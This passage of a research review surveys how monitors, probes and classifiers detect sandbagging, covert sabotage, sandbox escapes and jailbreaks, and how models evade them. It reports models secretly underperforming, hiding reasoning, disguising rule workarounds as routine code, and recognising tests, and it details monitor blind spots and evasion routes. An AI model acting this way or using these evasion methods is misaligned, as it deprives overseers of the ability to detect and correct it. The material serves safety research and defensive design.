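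The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It detected Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but its estimate for Oak fell from 93% to 49%. It finished with two correct verdicts out of five and still wrongly suspected two of the three harmless models.

AISI, which led the study, counts ten detection methods. The researchers tried some of them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

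| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms on harmless models |
| Prompting for better performance | Unreliable, although an 8-point improvement pointed to Oak |
| Making the model write in the user's voice | Not promising |
| Probes for deception | Detected one sandbagging model on many tasks, but also reacted to the planted habits |
| Probes for sandbagging | Some promise after the game |
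| Adding noise to activations | Some promise after the game |
| Sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into simpler features | Some promise after the game |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but also improved some harmless ones |
| Training on answers from other tests | Ineffective |
| Training the model not to refuse | Ineffective |

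Training on a single correct answer was the most effective method, but it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A model that improves after training may have been hiding an ability or may have just learned something. The researchers think the blue team would probably have caught Oak if there had been time to train it on a hacking exercise, but would have had difficulty avoiding some false alarms on harmless models.

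The probe results give some support for combining different kinds of detector. A probe still responded to one of the sandbagging models, even though the red team had made them hard to recognise from their text. However, the rules didn't allow the red team to train its models against probes, so the game doesn't show whether a model could learn to evade both text-based detection and probes.

The blue team also gained little from the probes because it didn't trust them. Such distrust can defeat a detector even when it works on bad models. An adversary that can't stop a probe from firing on a bad model may be able to make it fire on harmless ones too, until the operators ignore the alarms or raise the threshold.

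The study used only one blue team and a few models, so it can't give reliable detection rates. The red team also trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about it and their chain of thought couldn't reveal it. Taylor, Black and colleagues note that a model that reasoned about whether to sandbag might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the investigation.

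### Control over the reasoning text

A chain of thought is most useful to a monitor if the model can't easily control what it writes there. Early in 2026, researchers tested this by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while solving a genetics problem. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. OpenAI considered this good news, because a model that can't control its reasoning text may also be unable to disguise it.

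Later in the year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that when the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described a sunlit desk with a mug on it and still gave the correct answer.

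AISI found a similar increase in its own test, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Astra, although control was much weaker over long stretches of reasoning. OpenAI does not know what caused the increase. In the earlier study, models got worse at controlling their reasoning with more reinforcement learning (training by reward), but Astra got better. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text.

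The increase came with a growing ability to work without written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without writing out any steps, Astra could solve half of maths problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

A model with these abilities can keep a plan out of its reasoning by writing about something else or writing nothing. Reasoning that the task requires is harder to hide. OpenAI gave Astra maths problems that took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the extra work every time.

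### Misbehaviour that actions reveal

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) introduced tests in which a monitor has to infer facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, its actions or both. Monitors generally did better when the model reasoned for longer, and much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions.

OpenAI repeated these tests on Astra without asking it to hide anything. Astra's reasoning was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out the relevant evidence. But its actions were more revealing. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, and Astra usually hid them in more conspicuous places. So reasoning and actions did not both become less useful as evidence.

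OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave, in most cases while hiding it from the monitors:

| Astra's instructions | Monitor that reads only the reasoning | Monitor that also reads the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy system | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
| Attack the decoy, with a warning that a monitor reads the reasoning | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every successful attack |
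| Secretly escape a restricted environment | Missed some escapes | Missed none |
| Secretly sabotage copies of OpenAI's services | Missed some sabotage | Missed almost none |
| Secretly fail questions about dangerous knowledge | Caught less than 11% | Caught almost none |
| Secretly fail programming tasks | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

Hiding its reasoning gives the model little protection from a monitor that also reads actions if the misbehaviour requires an obviously harmful action. It protects the model more when the misbehaviour is a wrong answer, because the answer looks like an honest mistake and the monitor needs the reasoning to detect the intention.

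The last two rows are close to joint evasion. If both monitors had examined the same deliberately wrong answers about dangerous knowledge, together they would have caught little more than 11%, even if they never caught the same one. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. It is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the reasoning.

The monitors in the right-hand column were not all the same. In the sabotage test, OpenAI used a very sensitive monitor made for that test, without much concern for false alarms. Its production monitoring system was less successful, and Astra sometimes avoided the highest-priority alert, which calls the security team. For the deliberately wrong answers, the column shows results from the first layer of the production system.

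### Would a model evade its monitors unprompted?

OpenAI came closest to observing spontaneous evasion in the decoy test. It told Astra to attack the decoy, and in the second row of the table it also mentioned the monitor without asking Astra to evade it. Astra then wrote far less reasoning, and none at all in some of its successful attacks. But mentioning the monitor made no noticeable difference in the test with questions about dangerous knowledge.

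AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being told to. Taylor, *Loss of Oversight*'s lead author, personally thinks monitors can usually catch today's models when they deliberately do bad things.

Tests may underestimate spontaneous misbehaviour if models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that it was well aligned.

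*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports on a November 2026 OpenAI study that compared tests with ordinary use for six models. The models wrote in their reasoning that they suspected they were being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions analysed from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. These figures count only suspicions that the models wrote down.

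Less revealing reasoning also makes it harder to measure whether a model's behaviour has improved. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI employees, the company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so part of the reduction could have come from Astra revealing less. That probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Astra also did better on tests that checked its actions. When the models weren't told to attack the decoy system, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting and Astra never did.

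### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Showing a monitor a model's full reasoning can make it miss more violations. In a security simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the reasoning.

The figures come from OpenAI's system card. According to Exame, the card doesn't include the number of records AISI compared or an explanation of why the monitor got worse. The miss rates alone don't show whether the monitor also raised fewer false alarms. It may have become less likely to flag any record, including harmless ones.

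This result is consistent with the rule that an extra detector can't increase misses when any alarm is enough, because AISI gave one monitor more to read rather than adding a second monitor with its own alarm. A single monitor has to combine all the evidence into one verdict, so a plausible explanation in the reasoning can outweigh a suspicious action. For example, suppose the monitor raises an alarm when its total score is above zero. If the action adds 3 points and the explanation subtracts 4, the total is −1 and the monitor raises no alarm. A separate monitor that saw only the action would still raise one.

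If AISI had run both versions of its monitor on the same records and accepted an alarm from either, the two together would have missed at most 19%, because the version that saw only actions would still have caught 81% whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. But harmless records would have had two chances to trigger a false alarm.

In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a plausible explanation misled a monitor. The AI model Astra redirected a request to an unmonitored copy of a model, but presented the change as a permitted test and carried on with genuine work. The monitor could read both Astra's reasoning and its actions, but did not rate this as suspicious enough to flag.

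The reasoning can therefore help or hurt a monitor, depending on whether it contains an admission or an excuse. In one of OpenAI's programming tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but such descriptions give a monitor less evidence. The problem may be growing, as *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

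AISI also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Related models may share training data and methods, so a monitor might accept the excuses that a related model writes. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the same cases would be hard for both models.

A shared blind spot can't by itself explain the rise from 19% to 51%, because the monitor and the model came from the same family in both conditions. The blind spot might explain why the reasoning was so persuasive. To find out, AISI would need to give the same records, with and without the reasoning, to a monitor from another company.

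For a time, however, OpenAI asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI's repeat of the *Monitoring Monitorability* tests had the same limitation, since it used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to monitor Astra's reasoning.

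## What makes joint evasion costly?

Detectors can be useful even if an adversary could eventually evade all of them. Evasion may spoil the result the adversary wanted, or take so long that the developer notices and fixes the weakness. Developers can try to make both outcomes more likely, but most of the evidence comes from tests of single detectors, and some of it comes from other fields.

### When evasion spoils the result

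A model that has to keep its activations looking harmless has less freedom to use them for its task. Bailey and colleagues found that evading monitors made models worse at writing database queries in SQL, a loss they call an "obfuscation tax". Yet in the same study, attacks that evaded harmfulness probes still succeeded 90% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that a loosely worded harmful answer can still count as a success, while a query with one wrong condition returns the wrong data.

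Evading several detectors at once should reduce task performance more when the detectors constrain the activations more tightly. Ten linear probes constrain only ten weighted sums of an activation's values. If the activation has 4,000 values, it can still change in at least 3,990 independent directions without altering any of the ten scores. Adding linear probes therefore reduces an adversary's task performance only slightly, unless the task depends on the directions the probes measure.

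A detector can constrain an attacker more by following a prompt through the whole model. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless prompts at each layer, and flags the prompt if its closest neighbours change unusually between layers. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it caught 85% of the prompts from an adversary who knew how it worked, so at most 15% can have both passed it and obtained a harmful answer. But Zhang and colleagues designed both the detector and the attack on it, and many published defences have failed once other researchers attacked them.

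A model can learn to evade a probe without damaging its general abilities. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) describe a model that reduced probes' recall to 4% while its benchmark scores changed by between −3.4 and +1.7 points. This is consistent with the result on database queries, because the researchers supplied the text that the model had to hide, so it never had to do difficult work and evade a probe at the same time.

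Neither experiment shows whether the loss persists in stronger models. A stronger model should have more spare capacity on any given task, so the loss on that task may shrink. But an adversary with a stronger model will probably use it for harder tasks, where the loss may reappear. The tests of GPT-6 Astra are consistent with both possibilities. It could do more without written reasoning than its predecessor, but a monitor still caught it whenever it worked secretly on maths problems that needed long reasoning. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure the loss on tasks that each model can only just manage, rather than on the same task for every model.

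Evasion can also conflict directly with the adversary's aim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, measured this outside AI safety, in the detection of Twitter accounts that governments run to influence public opinion. They built simulated accounts from the posting records of real campaigns and trained them to avoid detection, attract reactions, or do both. The table gives the change in their survival against a fixed detector, in percentage points, compared with accounts that only imitated real campaigns.

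| How the account started | Trained to evade | Trained to attract reactions | Trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating real campaigns | +17 | −11 | +5 |
| Already trained to attract reactions | +25 | +2 | +13 |
| Already trained to evade an earlier detector | +32 | −5 | +29 |

The first two kinds of account lost 12 points each when they pursued reactions as well as evasion, but the third lost only 3. Tian and Rizoiu attribute the conflict to fast, emotional retweeting, which attracts reactions but is also what Twitter had caught real campaigns doing. The third kind of account mostly avoided this conflict, so a developer who measures the loss for one adversary may overestimate it for another.

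A detector that looks for the harmful action itself can create a similar conflict for AI systems that take actions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated records of AI agents at work. In some, a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, material that the agent read, such as an email, contained a malicious instruction. One monitor read everything up to the current step and evaluated only the agent's latest action. With its threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless records, it caught 94% of the split tasks and 99.7% of those with a planted instruction.

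A second monitor read the same text but judged the intent of the whole conversation. It did as well on the split tasks but was almost useless on the planted instructions, where no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63%. It flagged harmless records because they also contained a planted instruction, even though the agent had ignored it.

Mixing innocent requests into the split tasks lowered the monitors' recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points. A user could disguise the requests, but the agent still had to take a step such as sending the stolen data. However, none of these simulated adversaries was trying to evade the monitors. Pramod and colleagues state that good results on their benchmark do not measure robustness to an adversary who is trying to evade them.

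### Retraining the detectors

A developer who discovers that an adversary is evading a probe can retrain the probe. Keenan and colleagues retrained probes in the ordinary way, using the altered model's activations on text where it wasn't evading detection. Recall on the evasive cases rose only from 4% to 14.6%. On other text the new probes were as accurate as the old ones, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

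The refit contained no examples of evasion. A developer could add some, but would first have to identify them. A different kind of detector can help. If 100 harmful attempts pass the probe and a guard model catches 90 of them, the developer has 90 new examples to train the probe on. The other 10 are joint evasions, which the developer finds out about only through its own testers, a later investigation or an outside report. From the 90 examples, the probe would learn to catch only what the guard already catches, which could make the two detectors less diverse.

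Developers can train detectors against simulated adversaries instead of waiting for real evasions. Tian and Rizoiu alternated between training their simulated accounts and training a detector. After reading each of an account's posts, the detector flagged the account, cleared it or waited for another post. After ten such contests with different accounts, they trained a single detector against all the resulting adversaries, from easiest to hardest.

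The new detector missed 15% of the adaptive accounts, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, while a detector trained only on archived campaigns missed 43%, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. At a 10% false-positive rate, the new detector also caught 73% of the real accounts in an archive from Russia's military intelligence agency, compared with 42% for the other detector.

The researchers then froze several detectors and trained new adversaries against each one for 100 rounds. The table shows the share of accounts that each detector missed afterwards.

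| What the detector trained on | New adversary that began by imitating real campaigns | New adversary already trained to attract reactions | New adversary already trained to evade an earlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 78% | 52% | 81% |
| Adversaries that began by evading an earlier detector | 64% | 41% | 31% |
| Adversaries from all ten contests, in random order | 37% | 26% | 34% |
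| Adversaries from all ten contests, easiest to hardest | 23% | 18% | 22% |

The detector in the second row was trained against only one kind of adversary. It did fairly well against that kind but missed 64% of another. Training against a wide range of adversaries gave better protection, and the order of training also mattered.

These results may not carry over to language models. The simulated accounts could choose only the emotion, type and timing of each post, while a separate model wrote the text. Someone who writes prompts has far more freedom. More than 100 rounds of adaptation might also have raised the miss rates further. The study tested each detector alone, so it doesn't show how retraining affects joint evasion.

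Developers should also be careful about which model they use as the adversary. Tian and Rizoiu could discard their simulated accounts after training. If a developer instead releases a model trained against detectors that keep improving, that model may have had practice in evasion.

### Detectors designed to differ

Developers usually combine existing detectors and hope that their weaknesses differ, but they could instead train detectors to differ from the start. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdROD* for the cameras of self-driving cars. An adversary can keep a car's software from detecting a stop sign by sticking a printed pattern on it. The defence generates ten detectors for each camera image, and in the basic version the car treats a sign as present if any of them finds it. The adversary therefore has to fool all ten, just as it would have to evade every detector in a stack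 that blocks on any alarm.

The ten detectors differ in two ways. Each has slightly different weights, generated from random numbers. Each also receives the image with the pixels shuffled inside small blocks, in an order that depends on the same random numbers, and training teaches it to recognise objects in images shuffled that way. Wu and colleagues call the combination of a detector with its own transformation of the input "functional diversity". They tested the two kinds of difference separately and together:

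| Differences between the detectors | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy on ordinary images (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 0.562 |
| Weights only | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Function only | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

With either kind of difference alone, about half or more of the attacks still succeeded. If each had stopped the same proportion of attacks when the two were combined, about 43% would have succeeded. Only 19.5% did, so the two kinds of difference strengthened each other.

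A detector that works differently from the others adds little protection if it does its job badly. Shuffling the pixels for an ordinary detector that had not learned to read shuffled images let attacks succeed 83.4% of the time instead of 72.8%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 0.132.

The basic version also lost accuracy on ordinary images, largely because any one detector could report an object that wasn't there. Wu and colleagues recovered most of the loss, bringing accuracy to 0.541, with a rule that treats disagreement as a sign of attack. The system accepts a low-confidence detection only if it is among those the ten detectors disagree on most. With this rule, attacks still succeeded only 19.5% of the time.

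Running ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one. A faster version runs one detector and starts the others only when a road sign it has been tracking suddenly disappears. In an outdoor test, this version took about five times as long as one detector on average. Attacks succeeded against it 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% when all ten detectors ran continuously. These results may be optimistic, because attacks succeeded 22% to 35% of the time in a separate test on another organisation's vehicle, depending on the pattern and the version of the defence.

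The study supports the idea that detectors miss fewer of the same attacks when their designers make them respond differently to the same disturbance. It is weak evidence of how well this works for language models. Someone attacking a stop sign has to print one pattern that works at changing distances and in changing light, and can't adjust it as the car approaches, while someone attacking a chatbot can choose any words and try again within seconds. Wu and colleagues also trained their detectors to differ, whereas a probe and a guard model differ only because they take different inputs.

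The direct evidence on language models is mixed. Leong compared four safety classifiers and found no strong evidence that a second classifier was better at catching attacks on the first when the two had different architectures, but four classifiers are too few to rule out an effect. Keenan and colleagues found that a model trained to evade one type of probe mostly failed to evade other types, but they doubt that this would protect against evasion that developed naturally.

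### What the adversary cannot see

A developer can also make evasion harder by limiting what the adversary learns, for example by hiding a detector's existence or its verdicts.

In one of Leong's tests, 49 adversarial prompts passed the classifier they were aimed at. A second classifier, which the adversary had not targeted, scored 37 of them differently enough to expose them. The best choice of second classifier exposed 46. In another experiment, the adversary knew about both classifiers and ended with both scores in the safe range on 11 of 20 prompts. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the second used closely related versions of one classifier and gave the adversary access to their weights. The samples are also small, and a prompt that passes two classifiers may still fail to get a harmful answer.

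An alarm for disagreement between detectors can't replace their ordinary alarms. When both classifiers already rated the content harmful, comparing their scores exposed only one case in 50. A developer would need one alarm for when either classifier rates the content harmful and another for when the two disagree sharply, and each alarm adds false positives.

A withheld detector is hard to keep secret if it blocks anything. An adversary who knows that a prompt passes the other detectors can infer from a refusal that something else blocked it. The developer could have the detector flag the account for later review instead, which reveals less but lets the user receive the harmful answer before anyone acts.

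Another option is to give the same refusal whichever detector flagged the request. An adversary then can't beat the detectors one at a time, because they can't see progress against the guard while the probe still flags the request. This makes their search closer to blind guessing. The drawback is that people with harmless requests don't learn why the system refused them or how to rephrase.

A developer can also choose detectors at random. Suppose it has ten detectors and checks each prompt with two of them. A prompt that can evade five of the ten has a 5/10 × 4/9 chance, or about 22%, of passing both checks. If the adversary submits it ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 92%. If all ten detectors ran every time, the prompt would never pass.

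Running a random subset of the detectors saves computation and hides information from an adversary, but it never catches more than running the full set would. It works better if the developer keeps each account's subset fixed or closes accounts after repeated alarms, because an adversary then can't keep retrying until it gets a subset it can evade.

Wu and colleagues' system uses a stronger form of randomness because it generates new detectors instead of choosing from a short list. Even an adversary who knew everything except the random numbers succeeded in at most 25.7% of cases, compared with 19.5% for one who knew only the original detector. A pattern prepared against ten generated detectors worked less well than one prepared against two, apparently because a single pattern couldn't fool so many at once.

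The usual objection to keeping detectors secret is that staff change jobs, files leak, and every verdict reveals a little about the detector. Wu and colleagues follow Shannon's maxim, the security rule that designers should assume the adversary knows the system. They keep only the random numbers secret, and the system can replace those for every image. A secret detector is much harder to replace once an adversary has worked out how it behaves. A developer who relies on secrecy may also skip the most important test, an attack by someone who knows the whole stack.

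Keeping the detectors secret can still delay an adversary. An adversary who has to learn about the detectors makes more failed attempts, and each gives the operator another chance to notice. If the developer replaces a detector before the adversary has learned to evade it, the adversary may have to start again. But replacing one probe with a similar one might hardly delay the adversary. In Keenan and colleagues' test, refitted probes still missed about 85% of the evasive cases.

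### Probes and text classifiers in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described systems that combine probes with language-model classifiers. The main measured advantage of these systems is that they detect as well or better with less computation, because the larger classifier examines only a small share of cases, about 5.5% in Anthropic's system.

The saving doesn't seem to have caused many false refusals, since the Anthropic system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. It is less clear whether the combination also made joint evasion harder, because the comparison with Anthropic's previous version is based on a single vulnerability.

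To catch attacks that get past the probe, a developer could also send the second classifier a random one in 20 of the exchanges that the probe does not flag, which would roughly double the cost. If an adversary got past the probe every time, the classifier would still have a 40% chance of examining at least one of ten exchanges, and a 99% chance over 100 exchanges. This would do little to stop someone who needs one short answer, but much more to stop someone who needs help with a long project, if the classifier detects the harm and the developer acts on the alarm.

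False alarms limit how many detectors a production system can include. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless records, 200 times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's system flagged. When they lowered the limit to 2%, five of six combinations of monitor and threat had no usable threshold. With most of the models they tested, monitors that judged actions also raised alarms in 28% to 48% of cases where the agent was about to refuse the request anyway. These alarms interrupt users or take up reviewers' time without preventing any harm.

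A detector can also stop working without anyone noticing, which leaves an adversary with one fewer to evade. Leong found that three reasoning models used as monitors gave no valid score in any of 100 trials when limited to 16 output tokens, because their hidden reasoning used them all. If the software treats a missing score as safe, every prompt passes. One of these models, o3, needed a limit of 46 tokens to score half of the harmless prompts but 117 to score half of the adversarial ones, so a limit that works in ordinary tests may fail on attacks.

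Pramod and colleagues encountered the same fault in a different model. When the model's reasoning used up the allowance, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, which is no better than guessing. The number of distinct scores also fell from 303 to 10, and an operator can check for such a drop without knowing which records are harmful. Treating every missing score as an alarm would remove this weakness, but any fault in the monitor would then block harmless users.
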